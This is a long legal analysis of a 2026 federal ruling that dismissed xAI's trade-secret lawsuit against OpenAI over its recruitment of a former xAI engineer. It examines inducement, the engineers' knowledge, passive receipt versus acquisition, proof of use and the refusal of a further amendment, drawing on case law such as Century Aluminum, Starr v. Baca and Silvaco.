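Judge Lin had given a similar warning in February when discussing Jimmy Fraiture. She wrote that inferring use from his copying alone "would automatically subject future employers" to potential liability, as quoted in the legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). In June she extended the concern from hiring people to interviewing them.

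The June warning is overstated if read literally. An employer would not face a plausible claim every time it asked about past work, because the candidate's former employer would still have to allege that the candidate had disclosed a trade secret. xAI might also have proposed a narrower rule, under which a question is suspicious only when the employer has a known technical gap and the candidate knows how a competitor filled it.

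But that narrower rule would still cover much ordinary recruitment. Companies hire specialists largely for skills their own staff lack, and the best candidates often work for a competitor that has those skills. If an ordinary interview question were enough to make inducement plausible, a company that believed a former engineer had said too much could reach discovery and demand its competitor's recruiting records and internal messages. Even an employer that expected to win would have reason to worry about the cost of the lawsuit.

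The danger is greater in California, which bans noncompete agreements and strengthened the ban from January 2024, as Tishler explains. Employees can now sue over such agreements, including ones they signed in other states. Trade-secret law is one of the few tools left to a company that wants to keep its staff, and a broad rule on inducement would make it more powerful. It is less certain that the ban has increased the number of lawsuits. Tishler cites a 2024 study by Giri, Dang and McKiernan, in which controlling for state population weakened the apparent link.

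A drawback of Lin's approach is that an employer that wants a competitor's secrets can ask broad questions and hope that an eager candidate will be indiscreet. The former employer can still sue the candidate, as xAI sued Li, but an individual may not be able to pay for what a large competitor has gained. Most employers that interview candidates are not seeking secrets, and xAI's complaint gave Lin no good way to distinguish those that are.

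### Three invented requests

A hypothetical example helps show when asking about past work might become inducement. An engineer who has promised to keep his employer's secrets interviews with a competitor, and the interviewer makes one of three requests.

An engineer asked to "describe a hard problem you solved" can answer without breaking his promise. He might choose a problem from his doctorate or a published paper, or explain one from work without giving the details of the solution. If he gives away those details, that is his choice. The request is little evidence of what the interviewer wanted, even if the competitor badly needs the solution.

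An interviewer who says "Explain your employer's unreleased training recipe" is asking for information that the employer has not made public. The interviewer should realise that the engineer cannot answer fully without breaking his promise. A judge could reasonably infer from this request that the competitor was encouraging him to disclose a secret, even though nobody had mentioned a document. However, the engineer may refuse, and a careless interviewer may be mistaken about what is already public.

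An engineer whom a competitor asks to "bring the files" has no proper way to comply unless their employer has agreed to share them. Asking for another company's internal files would also help show that the competitor knew whose they were. Apple later accused OpenAI of something similar, alleging that candidates were told to bring hardware parts for "show and tell".

These requests differ in whether the engineer could give a satisfactory answer and still keep his promise. Lin did not put it that way in the passages the press quoted, but the idea fits her reasoning. As she understood the complaint, xAI had alleged a request like the one about a hard problem, and reasons why OpenAI would have been pleased to hear the recipe.

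Some questions would be harder to classify. An interviewer might ask the engineer how he got reinforcement learning to work on a very large model. He could answer with general lessons or with his employer's exact method, and the wording of the question would not show which the interviewer wanted. Motive would then matter more, and the question would look more suspicious if the company was stuck on that problem, particularly if the interviewer kept pressing after a general answer. A technical gap might therefore still help to show inducement in another case, even though Lin rejected xAI's argument, because xAI had no specific question for the alleged gap to explain.

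### What xAI could have added

Each part of xAI's account of the recruitment had an ordinary explanation. The right-hand column below lists hypothetical facts that would have been harder to explain that way.

| What xAI alleged | The ordinary explanation | A fact that would have pointed to inducement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training | A company that is behind hires specialists | An internal message proposing to get xAI's methods from Li |
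| OpenAI asked Li to present his earlier work | Employers ask candidates about past projects | A request for the unpublished methods behind Grok 4 |
| OpenAI considered where Li would fit best | It had to decide which team he might join | A job offer that depended on his disclosing those methods |
| OpenAI remained interested after the presentation | It thought he was a good engineer | A request for more detail after its engineers recognised xAI's secrets |

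xAI would not have needed all of these. A single message asking Li how xAI had trained Grok 4, with a request for details that it had not published, would probably have made inducement plausible, because it would have connected the alleged motive to a request for the secret itself. A conditional job offer could have done the same without any explicit question about Grok. Beck Reed Riden had noted after the February ruling that xAI did not allege that OpenAI made Li's or Fraiture's employment depend on disclosing secrets.

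More detail about OpenAI's technical weakness would have helped much less. Even if Lin had accepted benchmark results, or complaints from OpenAI's own researchers about their progress, this evidence would only have strengthened the claim that OpenAI needed someone with Li's skills, which was never the weak part of xAI's case.

OpenAI's continued interest in Li after the presentation could not have caused a disclosure that had already happened, but it might have shown what OpenAI had hoped to hear, or encouraged Li to reveal more. An employer that recognises a competitor's secrets and invites the candidate back gives him a reason to think that further disclosures would be welcome. Otherwise, the invitation shows only that the employer liked him. By Tishler's account of the June ruling, OpenAI's continued interest could therefore show inducement only if OpenAI knew or had reason to know that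 Li had disclosed trade secrets. xAI tried to show that it did by pointing to a slide marked "confidential".

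## Knowledge: what the "confidential" slide could show

OpenAI's continued interest in Li could suggest inducement only if its engineers knew, or had reason to know, that he had disclosed trade secrets in the alleged presentation. The DTSA sets the same requirement for liability for acquiring a secret. For either argument, xAI could rely on facts that should have alerted the engineers and did not need an admission from anyone at OpenAI.

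xAI looked for those facts in a set of slides. heise online reports that Li had created the slides, that the first one included the words "confidential material", and that an xAI employee had found trade secrets on others. Tishler's post for Beck Reed Riden sets out the inferences that xAI drew from the label. Li displayed the marked slide or read it aloud. OpenAI's engineers took "confidential" to mean confidential to xAI. They also understood that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive.

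xAI needed all of these inferences to hold, and a chain of inferences can be much weaker than any one of its links. Suppose a reader thinks each step 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones are granted. The probability that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Judges do not calculate in this way, and a plausible claim need not be more likely than not. But Lin had to consider the whole chain, and each link had an innocent explanation.

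### Whether Li showed the slide

According to heise online, the second amended complaint did not allege that Li used the slides in the recruitment process. Tishler describes the first step in xAI's argument as Li displaying the slide or reading it aloud. Both accounts can be true if xAI alleged that the slides existed and that Li gave a presentation, then asked Lin to infer that he had used the slides in it. The choice between "displayed" and "read aloud" also suggests that xAI did not know how Li had given the presentation.

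The inference was plausible, since someone giving a talk about his work may well use slides he has on it. But Li may also have made the slides for colleagues at xAI, where a confidentiality label would be routine, and spoken to OpenAI without them. If he made them for use inside xAI, the label clearly referred to xAI's information, but there is less reason to think OpenAI saw it. If he made them for OpenAI, its engineers probably saw the label, but it is less clear whose information the label referred to.

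Reading the slides aloud would have been an even weaker source of knowledge, because speakers do not usually read out the label on the first slide. Engineers who heard only the technical content would not have known about the label.

A message sending the slides to OpenAI would have settled much of this, and even the date Li created the file might have helped. xAI may have had trouble finding such records. In its complaint against Li, xAI alleged that he had deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed files before uploading them. If so, he may have destroyed evidence that xAI also needed against OpenAI, but that loss would not make up for the missing allegation.

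According to heise online, Lin also found that the "confidential" label would not have shown the necessary knowledge even if Li had used the slides.

### Whose confidences the label protected

Li had signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI while applying for the job, so the engineers could have taken "confidential material" to refer to his promise to keep the recruitment process private rather than to any duty he owed xAI.

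This is the least convincing of the innocent explanations. A company that asks a candidate for such an agreement normally wants to protect what it tells him, and he has no obvious need to label slides about his own past work confidential. Li was also still an xAI employee, so an engineer who saw him open a talk on his work with the words "confidential material" might well have thought of xAI first.

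The explanation is still possible. Li had reason to keep his job search quiet, and a cautious candidate might mark anything he prepared for a prospective employer as confidential. He might also have wanted to protect his own ideas. The label, as reported, did not name the owner of the information. If it had read "xAI confidential", OpenAI could hardly have relied on its own agreement with Li to explain it.

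### Sensitive information and trade secrets

Even engineers who knew the label referred to xAI might not have known that Li was disclosing a trade secret. A company can mark a document confidential for many reasons, and the label does not establish that the contents meet the statutory definition of a trade secret.

xAI's own employment contract illustrates the difference. As quoted in xAI's complaint against Li, it defines confidential information as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company. Trade secrets are one item in a long list that also includes ideas, know-how and designs, and a further clause covers other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. News that an internal project was running late might fall within that definition without being a trade secret. An employee who followed the contract could properly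 mark a slide confidential in either case.

The complaint against Li also describes how xAI protected its information, including security training, background checks and encrypted disks. These measures help show that xAI had trade secrets. OpenAI's engineers could not see the measures, though they would probably have assumed that a competitor took precautions similar to OpenAI's.

The engineers would have found it harder to judge whether a method was generally known. Researchers publish so much about reinforcement learning that an engineer could easily mistake a competitor's private technique for a variation on a published one. The xAI employee who found trade secrets in the slides was better placed to know what the company had kept private. That employee's opinion might support an allegation that the slides contained secrets, but it was weak evidence of what an outsider would have recognised.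 According to heise online, the label was on the first slide and the alleged secrets were on others, so the engineers would also have had to work out which parts of the talk the label covered.

xAI's best answer is that these were not ordinary outsiders. Engineers at a leading AI company know roughly which details its competitors publish and which they withhold. xAI had claimed in its complaint against Li that trade secrets protected nearly all of its developments, including its "tuning methods". If Li had explained exactly how xAI trained Grok 4, in the month of its release, specialists in the same field would have had good reason to suspect that they were hearing a secret.

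But that argument depends on what Li said, and the label adds little. A detailed account of unpublished methods might have alerted the engineers without any label. If Li spoke only in general terms, his remarks would not have been recognisable as a trade secret, even with the word "confidential" on an opening slide.

### *Century Aluminum* and the untraceable shares

Tishler uses *In re Century Aluminum*, a securities case from the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Lin, to explain why xAI's chain failed. In that 2013 decision, also known as *Eric Petzschke v. Century Aluminum Company*, Judge Paul Watford considered what a plaintiff must allege when the same facts fit both a lawful and an unlawful explanation.

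The plaintiffs had bought shares in Century Aluminum, a metals company, in late January 2009. They said the documents for a new share offering were misleading. The law they relied on let them sue only if their shares came from that offering of 24.5 million shares. More than 49 million older shares were already on the market, so at most one share in three was new. The plaintiffs had bought on the open market, where buyers usually cannot tell new shares from old ones.

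The plaintiffs alleged that their shares were "directly traceable" to the offering, citing dates, prices and a sharp rise in trading. One had bought 5,000 shares at $4.56 on the date of the offering document, when the offering price was $4.50. Watford found that these facts were just as consistent with the purchase of older shares. Another plaintiff had told his broker to buy in the offering itself, and the broker had used a bank with close ties to one of the firms selling the new shares. These facts were also insufficient, because the bank could have filled the order with older shares it held. Alleging that the bank held only new shares might have been enough.

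The rule Watford applied covers cases in which a lawful and an unlawful explanation compete and cannot both be true. A plaintiff cannot rely on facts that are "merely consistent with" the unlawful explanation if they are also consistent with the lawful one. The plaintiff must allege something more, such as "facts tending to exclude the possibility" that the lawful explanation is true. The added facts must count against the lawful explanation but need not disprove it, which would be a lot to ask before discovery.

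The audience that saw the slide marked "confidential material" might have recognised xAI's trade secrets. It might also have thought the notice concerned the recruitment process, or have heard sensitive information but no trade secret. The innocent explanations would have been less plausible if Li had said that xAI had never published the method, or if one of the engineers had asked whether he was allowed to discuss it. According to Tishler, xAI alleged no such facts.

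### *Starr v. Baca* and the sheriff's warnings

Two years before *Century Aluminum*, the same appeals court stated a rule that seems much more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Starr v. County of Los Angeles* (2011), usually cited as *Starr v. Baca*, Judge William Fletcher wrote that a complaint survives if both sides' explanations are plausible. A judge may dismiss it only when the defendant's explanation is "so convincing" that the plaintiff's is implausible.

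Dion Starr alleged that in January 2006, while he was an inmate in the Los Angeles County jail, a deputy opened his cell to a group of other inmates, who stabbed him 23 times. He sued the county sheriff, Leroy Baca, personally, claiming that Baca had known of the danger in his jails and done nothing. Baca had not been there, so the claim depended on what he knew, as xAI's claim depended on what OpenAI's engineers knew.

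Starr's complaint described the warnings Baca had received over almost a decade. The US Justice Department wrote to him in 1997 about abuse by deputies and violence among inmates, and he signed an agreement to correct the problems. He received official reports of one killing after another, and in February 2005 a special counsel reported to him that supervision at the main jail was lax. Fletcher saw no obvious innocent explanation for Baca's failure to act after so many warnings, and the court reversed the dismissal by two votes to one.

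Judge Stephen Trott dissented. He thought allegations about what the sheriff "could" or "should" have known amounted to an admission that Starr had no facts. Baca's department had about 16,000 employees, and Trott considered it a fallacy to infer that its head knew of particular incidents in a jail. That objection would have had less force against xAI, because if Li gave the talk, OpenAI's engineers heard it themselves, and the doubt was about what they understood.

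The appeals court issued *Century Aluminum* in January 2013 and amended it in April to add a paragraph explaining how its rule fits with the one in *Starr*. Watford wrote that the two decisions were consistent because Starr had alleged facts that tended to rule out the possibility that Baca was ignorant, while the investors' explanation was "merely possible rather than plausible". A judge must therefore decide whether the plaintiff's explanation is plausible before asking whether the defendant has another one.

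If the plaintiff's explanation and the innocent one are both plausible, *Starr* lets the complaint proceed. A judge in Lin's district applied it this way in March 2018, holding that the plaintiffs survived a motion to dismiss because an equally plausible interpretation favoured them. vLex, a legal database, lists that decision among those citing *Starr*. Tishler's summary of *Century Aluminum* is therefore a little too strict, because it requires a plaintiff to allege facts tending to exclude an innocent explanation that is "equally plausible".

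Judges can still disagree about which side of the line a complaint falls on. The Ninth Circuit (2022), which had decided both *Starr* and *Century Aluminum*, later heard a case in which a student named Waln accused her school district of enforcing its dress rules selectively. Another student had worn a cap with a secular message. The majority found Waln's claims plausible. Judge Baker disagreed because nothing she alleged tended to exclude the possibility that the other student had simply broken the rules.

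### Which decision fits the slide

*Starr* is closer to xAI's case in subject, since both concern what a defendant knew, but xAI's allegations are closer in quality to those in *Century Aluminum*. In *Starr*, Baca had received repeated written warnings that described the danger directly. xAI relied on one ambiguous label, on a slide that OpenAI's engineers may never have seen, and needed further inferences to get from the label to their knowledge of a trade secret.

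The comparison with the investors is imperfect, because the number of older shares on the market gave the court a concrete reason to doubt their explanation. No similar figure exists for what engineers think when they see a confidentiality notice, so a judge has to rely on common sense, and sensible people could read the notice differently. If the meaning of "confidential" had been the only thing in doubt, *Starr* would have given xAI a good argument for letting the case proceed.

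*Starr* itself gives a reason to be cautious about extending that argument to a dispute between competitors. Fletcher observed that the Supreme Court seemed to demand more of plaintiffs in some complex commercial cases, where the cost of discovery can push a defendant into settling a weak claim. He called the Court's decisions on the subject "perplexing" and did not say which kinds of case required the stricter approach. xAI's lawsuit was a commercial case in which discovery would have been expensive.

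Lin's conclusion on knowledge is therefore sound for the complaint as published accounts describe it, mainly because of the missing allegation about the slides and the doubt over what the engineers would have recognised. A stronger complaint might have alleged that Li put the marked slide on a screen and then explained, in unpublished detail, how xAI had trained Grok 4. OpenAI would then have had to suggest that its specialists misunderstood the label and also failed to recognise the value of what followed. That is possible, but not convincing enough to make xAI's explanation implausible. On those facts, *Starr* would have been the better guide, and xAI should have won the argument about knowledge. By heise online's account, xAI would still have lost the case, because it had not alleged that OpenAI did more than receive what Li disclosed.

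## Receipt and acquisition: why hearing a secret was not misappropriation

Lin's ruling on acquisition would have defeated even that stronger complaint. According to heise online, the law prohibits actively acquiring a secret, exploiting it or passing it on, and xAI had not alleged that OpenAI did any of these.

xAI had alleged passive receipt, which means being given information without having sought it. As Tishler explains in the Beck Reed Riden post on the June ruling, a company that only receives a secret has neither disclosed nor used it, so its conduct is at most acquisition. Lin held that acquisition requires active conduct. OpenAI later relied on her statement that "passive receipt of trade secrets" was "not enough" when it asked the court to make xAI pay its legal fees.

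OpenAI had made a version of this argument from the start. Its first argument in its October 2025 motion was that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about any trade secrets. OpenAI also denies ever acquiring any, according to The Star's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Tishler describes the acquisition ground as the one "with the longer reach". Few future cases will depend on an ambiguous label on a slide, but any company whose job candidate reveals a secret could cite Lin's view that passively receiving one is not misappropriation.

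### *Silvaco*, *Ganatra* and the meaning of "acquire"

Tishler writes that Lin's reasoning "tracks" *Silvaco v. Intel*, a 2010 California decision. Tishler also cites *Business Solutions v. Ganatra*, a 2020 federal decision, as further support. Neither Tishler nor heise online reports which authorities Lin cited on this point.

Silvaco Data Systems sold SmartSpice, a program that simulates electronic circuits so engineers can test designs before building them. In December 2000 it sued a competitor, Circuit Semantics, alleging that two former Silvaco employees had helped the competitor put Silvaco's secrets into a program called DynaSpice. Silvaco won a judgment and then sued several of Circuit Semantics' customers, including Intel.

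Intel bought the program DynaSpice and only ever had it in executable form, the strings of numbers that a computer runs. Silvaco's secrets were in its source code, the text that programmers write, and Intel could not recover that text from the executable. A California appeal court therefore held that Intel had not misappropriated the secrets (Rushing, 2010, *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp*). California's highest court effectively ended the dispute in August 2010 (Meyer, 2010, *Calif. High Court Snuffs Out Intel Trade Secrets Suit*).

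To decide whether Intel had acquired the source code, Rushing consulted the Oxford English Dictionary. In its broadest sense, "acquire" means to receive or come into possession of something, but Rushing thought the word usually implies "pointed conduct intended to secure dominion over the thing". On that reading, someone who passively receives a trade secret, but neither discloses nor uses it, has not misappropriated it.

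*Silvaco* is a weaker authority for Lin's ruling than this passage suggests. Intel never had the source code, so it had not acquired the secrets under even the broadest definition, and the court did not need to choose a narrower one. Later judges may find remarks that weren't needed to decide the case persuasive, but they do not have to follow them. Rushing also expressly left the "outer limits" of acquisition undecided, and was writing about people who come into possession of a secret inadvertently. Their position differs from that of engineers who invite a competitor's employee to talk about his work and realise halfway through that he is giving away secrets.

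*Ganatra* fits Lin's ruling more closely. In the sentence Tishler quotes, a federal trial court in southern California wrote that people acquire a trade secret when they "actively seek to gain ownership or control" of it, but not when they are "merely a passive recipient". That sentence is not limited to accidental receipt, so it would cover a company that knew what it was hearing. But another trial court's decision did not bind Lin.

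### A method volunteered, requested and used

Suppose an engineer knows his employer's unpublished method for scoring a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and has promised to keep it secret. He applies for a job at a competitor.

Suppose the interviewer asks the engineer about his past work and he volunteers the method. He has disclosed a trade secret without his employer's consent, so his employer can sue him for misappropriation. The competitor has received the secret but, on Lin's reading, has not acquired it, even if its engineers recognise it immediately. As Tishler puts it, the candidate creates legal exposure for himself but not, "without more", for the company interviewing him.

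The result changes if a recruiter asks him for the scoring method and he explains it. The competitor has then acquired the secret through its own efforts, by encouraging him to break his promise, which Congress listed as an improper means. A recruiter who knows enough to ask for an unpublished method will usually know that the candidate should not reveal it. The employer could sue the competitor for acquiring the secret, even if nobody there ever used it.

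If the competitor then uses the method to train its next model, it no longer matters whether the engineer volunteered the method or the recruiter asked for it. The competitor is liable if, when it uses the method, it knows or has reason to know that the information came from someone who owed a duty of secrecy. A company that innocently heard the method in July could therefore be liable for using it in September if the engineer's employer sent it a detailed warning in August.

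The distinction is not always so clear in real cases. In *Comet Technologies v. XP Power*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in July 2026, a Comet employee named Mason spoke to a headhunter working for XP and offered to bring a "crew" who could supply a "turnkey", or already finished, product design. The headhunter recorded the call and sent it to XP's chief executive and other senior executives, asking them to keep it strictly confidential and adding, "You will see why."

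Mason volunteered that offer, so an executive who only opened the message would have been a passive recipient, unlike one who wrote back to accept. Beyond the call, Comet also made a claim about use, asking the jury for the research and development costs that XP had allegedly avoided by stealing its secrets. The jury found for Comet, although the Ninth Circuit later ordered a new trial for a reason unrelated to the recording.

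### Whether the federal statute requires active conduct

The DTSA's definition of misappropriation refers to "acquisition of a trade secret of another" by a person with the necessary knowledge, and does not contain the word "active". The requirement of active conduct comes from judges' interpretation of "acquisition", and *Silvaco* interpreted a different law, California's CUTSA.

That difference matters less than it may seem. CUTSA defines misappropriation by acquisition in the same words as the DTSA, because California and Congress both based their definitions on a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Federal judges in California often analyse claims under the two statutes together.

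In *Comet*, the Ninth Circuit treated the DTSA and California law differently where their wording differed. Under the DTSA, information is a trade secret only if competitors cannot readily find it out by proper means. The California definition that Rushing quoted in *Silvaco* has no such condition. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict*, the court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had wrongly given XP the burden of proving this point. The two laws use the same wording on acquisition, so *Comet* gives no reason to reject *Silvaco*.

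Rushing reasoned that a person does not ordinarily acquire something inadvertently. A better objection to this is that both statutes refer elsewhere to knowledge of a trade secret "acquired by accident or mistake", a phrase that Rushing quoted later in the same opinion. The legislators evidently thought that a person could acquire a secret without trying to.

Lin's defenders could reply that this phrase appears in the provision on disclosure and use. Under that provision, someone who learns a secret by accident becomes liable only by disclosing or using it, which is the result *Silvaco* reached. This reply is sound for accidents, but it does not explain why the same rule should apply to a company that knows it is hearing stolen information.

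The statute already protects companies that have no reason to suspect anything, however broadly a judge defines acquisition. Requiring active conduct therefore helps only companies that knew, or should have known, that they were receiving something improper, and those companies have the weakest claim to protection.

Federal criminal law provides an argument for each side. *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90* contains the DTSA's definitions and also makes theft of trade secrets a crime. Under § 1832, that crime can consist of knowingly receiving, buying or possessing a stolen secret. Lin's reading is supported by the fact that Congress wrote that provision in 1996, so it already had a broader word available in the same chapter when it chose "acquisition" for civil claims in 2016.

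It would be somewhat odd if a company could commit a crime by receiving a secret and yet owe its owner nothing. But a prosecutor must also prove that the recipient meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Someone who merely listens to a talk may have no such intention.

In *ClearOne v. Chiang* (2007), a federal court in Utah held a software customer liable because he knew that his seller had obtained the underlying code improperly, according to Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts*. Silvaco cited the decision against Intel, but Rushing declined to follow it. The decision does not directly contradict Lin's, since it applied Utah law to a customer who was running the software, but it shows that a federal court has treated knowledge of an improper source as grounds for liability.

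### The danger of liability for listening

The main argument for Lin's reading is practical. If hearing a secret were enough, a company would become liable as soon as a job candidate revealed one. The company can return or delete an unsolicited document, but its engineers cannot forget a conversation. They would then possess the information, and Lin had already held in February that mere possession is not misappropriation. Tishler likewise warns that treating passive receipt as acquisition comes close to imposing liability for possession.

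California courts have other reasons to resist that result. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a startup sued Apple for misappropriation, among other claims, and lost. The court explained that holding former employees liable for using their own knowledge would in effect impose a noncompete agreement on them retroactively. California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine out of the same concern. Proskauer's *Failing To Take Proper Precautions, Hooked Media Lets Trade Secret Misappropriation Claim* (2021) describes the *Hooked* decision as reaffirming long-standing principles.

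This argument is strong when a company doesn't realise it is hearing a secret, but weaker when it does. An interviewer who realises that a candidate is revealing a competitor's secrets can stop the candidate, and the company can keep anyone who heard them away from related projects. A judge could have adopted a narrower rule under which a company acquires a secret if it recognises the secret and chooses to let the candidate continue.

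Under Lin's rule, a company that recognises the secret and sits silently through the rest of the talk is not liable for listening, but this gap is fairly small. If its engineers ask for more detail, they are no longer passive, and if they later build with the method, the company is liable for use. The DTSA also lets a court act against threatened misappropriation, so an owner with evidence that a company plans to use its secret can sue before the product exists.

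"Passive" is still a generous description of OpenAI's alleged conduct, because OpenAI was recruiting Li, asked him to present his earlier work and had engineers listen to him. The description works only because Lin had already found that asking about past work was not asking for secrets. If xAI had plausibly alleged that OpenAI asked for the methods behind Grok 4, the same presentation would have been active acquisition. The acquisition ruling therefore depends on the inducement ruling, though not on what OpenAI's engineers knew.

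The rule is a reasonable reading of an undefined word, though the practical arguments for it are stronger than the textual ones. The outcome did not depend on it, because xAI's claim also failed on the knowledge requirement. A court deciding the point on a complaint with good evidence of knowledge would have to take the objections more seriously.

Even under a broader definition of acquisition, xAI would still have had to show how much of a secret Li had conveyed. A complete method for training a model may involve many choices, and a candidate could describe only some of them in a talk. Graves (2025) criticises two recent decisions holding that a defendant can be liable without acquiring or using a whole trade secret. Graves argues that the statutes do not allow this, and that the broader rule lets a company claim control over unprotected information by attaching it to a larger secret. A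 plaintiff can reduce the difficulty by defining its secret narrowly, for example as one scoring method instead of an entire training process, but the defendant can then more easily argue that researchers already knew it.

### Use, the missing alternative

xAI could have avoided the dispute over passive receipt by alleging that OpenAI had used the methods. Li never worked at OpenAI, so he could not have used them there. The engineers who allegedly heard his presentation could have, but xAI needed facts suggesting that they did.

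Rushing compared using a trade secret to baking a pie from a stolen recipe. A person who eats the pie does not use the recipe, even if he knows that the recipe's owner has accused the baker of theft. Intel was like the person eating the pie because it ran a program compiled from allegedly stolen code. Rushing added that a contrary rule would expose every buyer of software to lawsuits over how the seller had made it. By this reasoning, OpenAI would have used xAI's methods if it had trained a model with them, but the people who then asked ChatGPT questions would not have.

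In many industries an outsider can notice that a competitor has used a secret. Tishler collects examples in another post for Beck Reed Riden, all from cases in which judges refused to dismiss trade-secret claims:

- In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the defendant's software allegedly had the same oddities and bugs as Autodesk's, which it could have acquired only by copying large parts of the code.
- In *Yeiser v. Teknor Apex* (2017), a company that had never been able to make a compact hose received the plaintiff's confidential designs and then released a hose based on the same concept.
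- In *Applied Biological Laboratories v. Diomics* (2021), a company with no experience in an industry suddenly released a competing product after allegedly obtaining the plaintiff's secrets.

A training method leaves fewer visible traces. Two companies may reach similar results by different methods. A company could also benefit from a competitor's secret by skipping an experiment it now knows will fail, and the finished model would not show that the experiment had been skipped.

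Tishler attributes much of the difficulty to how poorly developers understand their own models. The post quotes Altman's May 2024 admission that OpenAI had not "solved interpretability", the problem of explaining how a model arrives at its outputs. It also quotes an April 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

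That explanation is only partly convincing. Interpretability would matter if xAI had to prove that one stolen technique gave a model a particular ability. But xAI could prove use by showing that OpenAI's engineers applied the technique, and they would probably have left evidence in training code, experiment logs and messages. A lawyer could read those records without understanding the model's inner workings. xAI's more immediate problem was that OpenAI held the records and did not have to hand them over before discovery.

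### What *WeRide* shows about indirect evidence

*WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019) shows how a plaintiff can get around that problem. By Tishler's account, WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware technology of copying source code for self-driving cars and starting a competitor, AllRide. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code because it did not yet have access to AllRide's.

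It relied instead on two things anyone could see, AllRide's advanced driving after only ten weeks and the position of its radar. Most competitors mounted theirs on the front bumper or rear-view mirror, but AllRide put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide's code required.

The two facts were more persuasive together than separately. A new company might have developed its technology quickly because it had hired exceptional engineers, and it might have chosen the same radar position by chance, but it was much harder to believe that it had done both without the code. To get its preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order, WeRide had to produce evidence and show that it was likely to win. xAI had to meet only the lower standard of plausibility, so weaker evidence of the same kind might have been enough.

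For an AI company, the equivalent of AllRide's ten weeks would be a sudden gain in exactly the ability that the stolen method was supposed to improve. xAI could have started such an argument from its allegation that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI, unlike the new company AllRide, was established and had large research teams. AI companies release better models so often that, as Tishler notes, an outsider would struggle to tell whether an improvement came from theft or from the company's own research.

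A distinctive detail would help more. Suppose a flaw in xAI's scoring system had caused Grok 4 to add an unnecessary step to a certain type of proof, and an OpenAI model began adding the same step soon after Li's presentation. That would resemble the shared bugs in *Autodesk*, although xAI would have to rule out other explanations, including that both companies had trained their models on the same public data.

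Patent applications could also be evidence. In *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022), the plaintiff could point to patents that the defendant had sought in closely related areas after the alleged theft. OpenAI's published research could serve the same purpose if it described a technique that xAI had kept secret. xAI could obtain either kind of document without discovery, and either would be more specific evidence than OpenAI's general progress.

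## Why the court refused a third attempt

Published accounts of the June ruling mention no evidence of that kind in xAI's complaint, so Lin had to decide whether to give the company another chance to find some, and she refused. A new complaint would have been xAI's fourth, but it counts as a third attempt here because Lin had ruled on only two of the previous three.

### When a plaintiff may try again

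Federal courts usually let a plaintiff correct a complaint. Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff amend once without permission within 21 days of the defendant's answer or motion to dismiss. xAI appears to have used that right in October 2025, since Beck Reed Riden dates xAI's first amended complaint to two weeks after OpenAI's motion. After that, a plaintiff needs the defendant's written consent or the judge's permission, and under the rule judges should "freely give leave when justice so requires".

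The Supreme Court explained what this means in *Foman v. Davis* (1962). Lenora Foman alleged that her father had promised not to make a will if she cared for her mother. Without a will, she would have been guaranteed a share of his estate. But he made one and left his property to his second wife. A district judge dismissed her claim because state law did not allow her to enforce an oral promise of this kind. Foman then asked to amend her complaint to seek payment for the care she had provided. The judge refused without giving a reason, and the Supreme Court held that this was an abuse of discretion.

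The Court also listed reasons that would justify a refusal, including undue delay, bad faith, unfair prejudice to the other side, repeated failure to fix defects through earlier amendments, and futility. An amendment is futile if the amended complaint would also fail.

xAI's request for time to look for facts to support its legal theory is harder for a judge to grant than Foman's request to apply a different legal theory to facts she already had.

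### The same gap in February and June

xAI had a strong case for another chance in February, because Lin had not ruled on its allegations before. It had already had plenty of warning about what was wrong with them. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI had pointed to the lack of allegations about its own conduct. Lin made much the same point in her tentative ruling on 30 January, and told xAI that it would have an opportunity to amend, as Law360 reported. The three weeks that she allowed in February look short, but xAI had 46 days between the tentative ruling and the deadline of 17 March.

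In June, Lin wrote that "xAI has failed to cure the deficiencies", according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026). xAI had tried to cure them by adding an account of how OpenAI recruited Li, but Lin saw only routine hiring in it. The claims still lacked a substantial enough connection to OpenAI, and she called further amendment "futile", according to Swift's *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit as US judge calls amending claims* (2026).

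Lin's reported reasons match two of those in *Foman*, though neither fits perfectly. xAI's failure was hardly "repeated", because it had amended only once in response to a ruling. Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025) likewise lists only one earlier update, evidently omitting the October revision.

"Futile" is also a strong word here, because a single message asking Li for Grok 4's training methods could have saved the claim. But xAI did not have such a message, and judges commonly treat a failed amendment as a sign that the plaintiff has nothing more to add, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc* (2009), a securities case in which it upheld a refusal to allow a further complaint.

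Amending one part of xAI's case would have been futile. Lin held that passively receiving a secret is not acquiring it, so xAI could not have saved a claim based on passive receipt by adding detail about what OpenAI's engineers understood. It needed evidence that OpenAI had sought or used the secrets.

### The requests for six more months

After the February dismissal, xAI asked Lin to pause the case for six months so it could investigate and strengthen its claims. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees. Lin refused the request on 9 March because xAI should have investigated the facts sufficiently before it sued, Bloomberg Law reported. The deadline stayed the same, and xAI filed its second amended complaint that month.

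xAI then renewed the request. It wanted permission to file another revised complaint in six months' time, and heise online reports that it hoped the parallel lawsuit against Li would by then have produced new evidence against OpenAI. Lin gave the same answer in June as in March: xAI should have obtained its evidence before suing.

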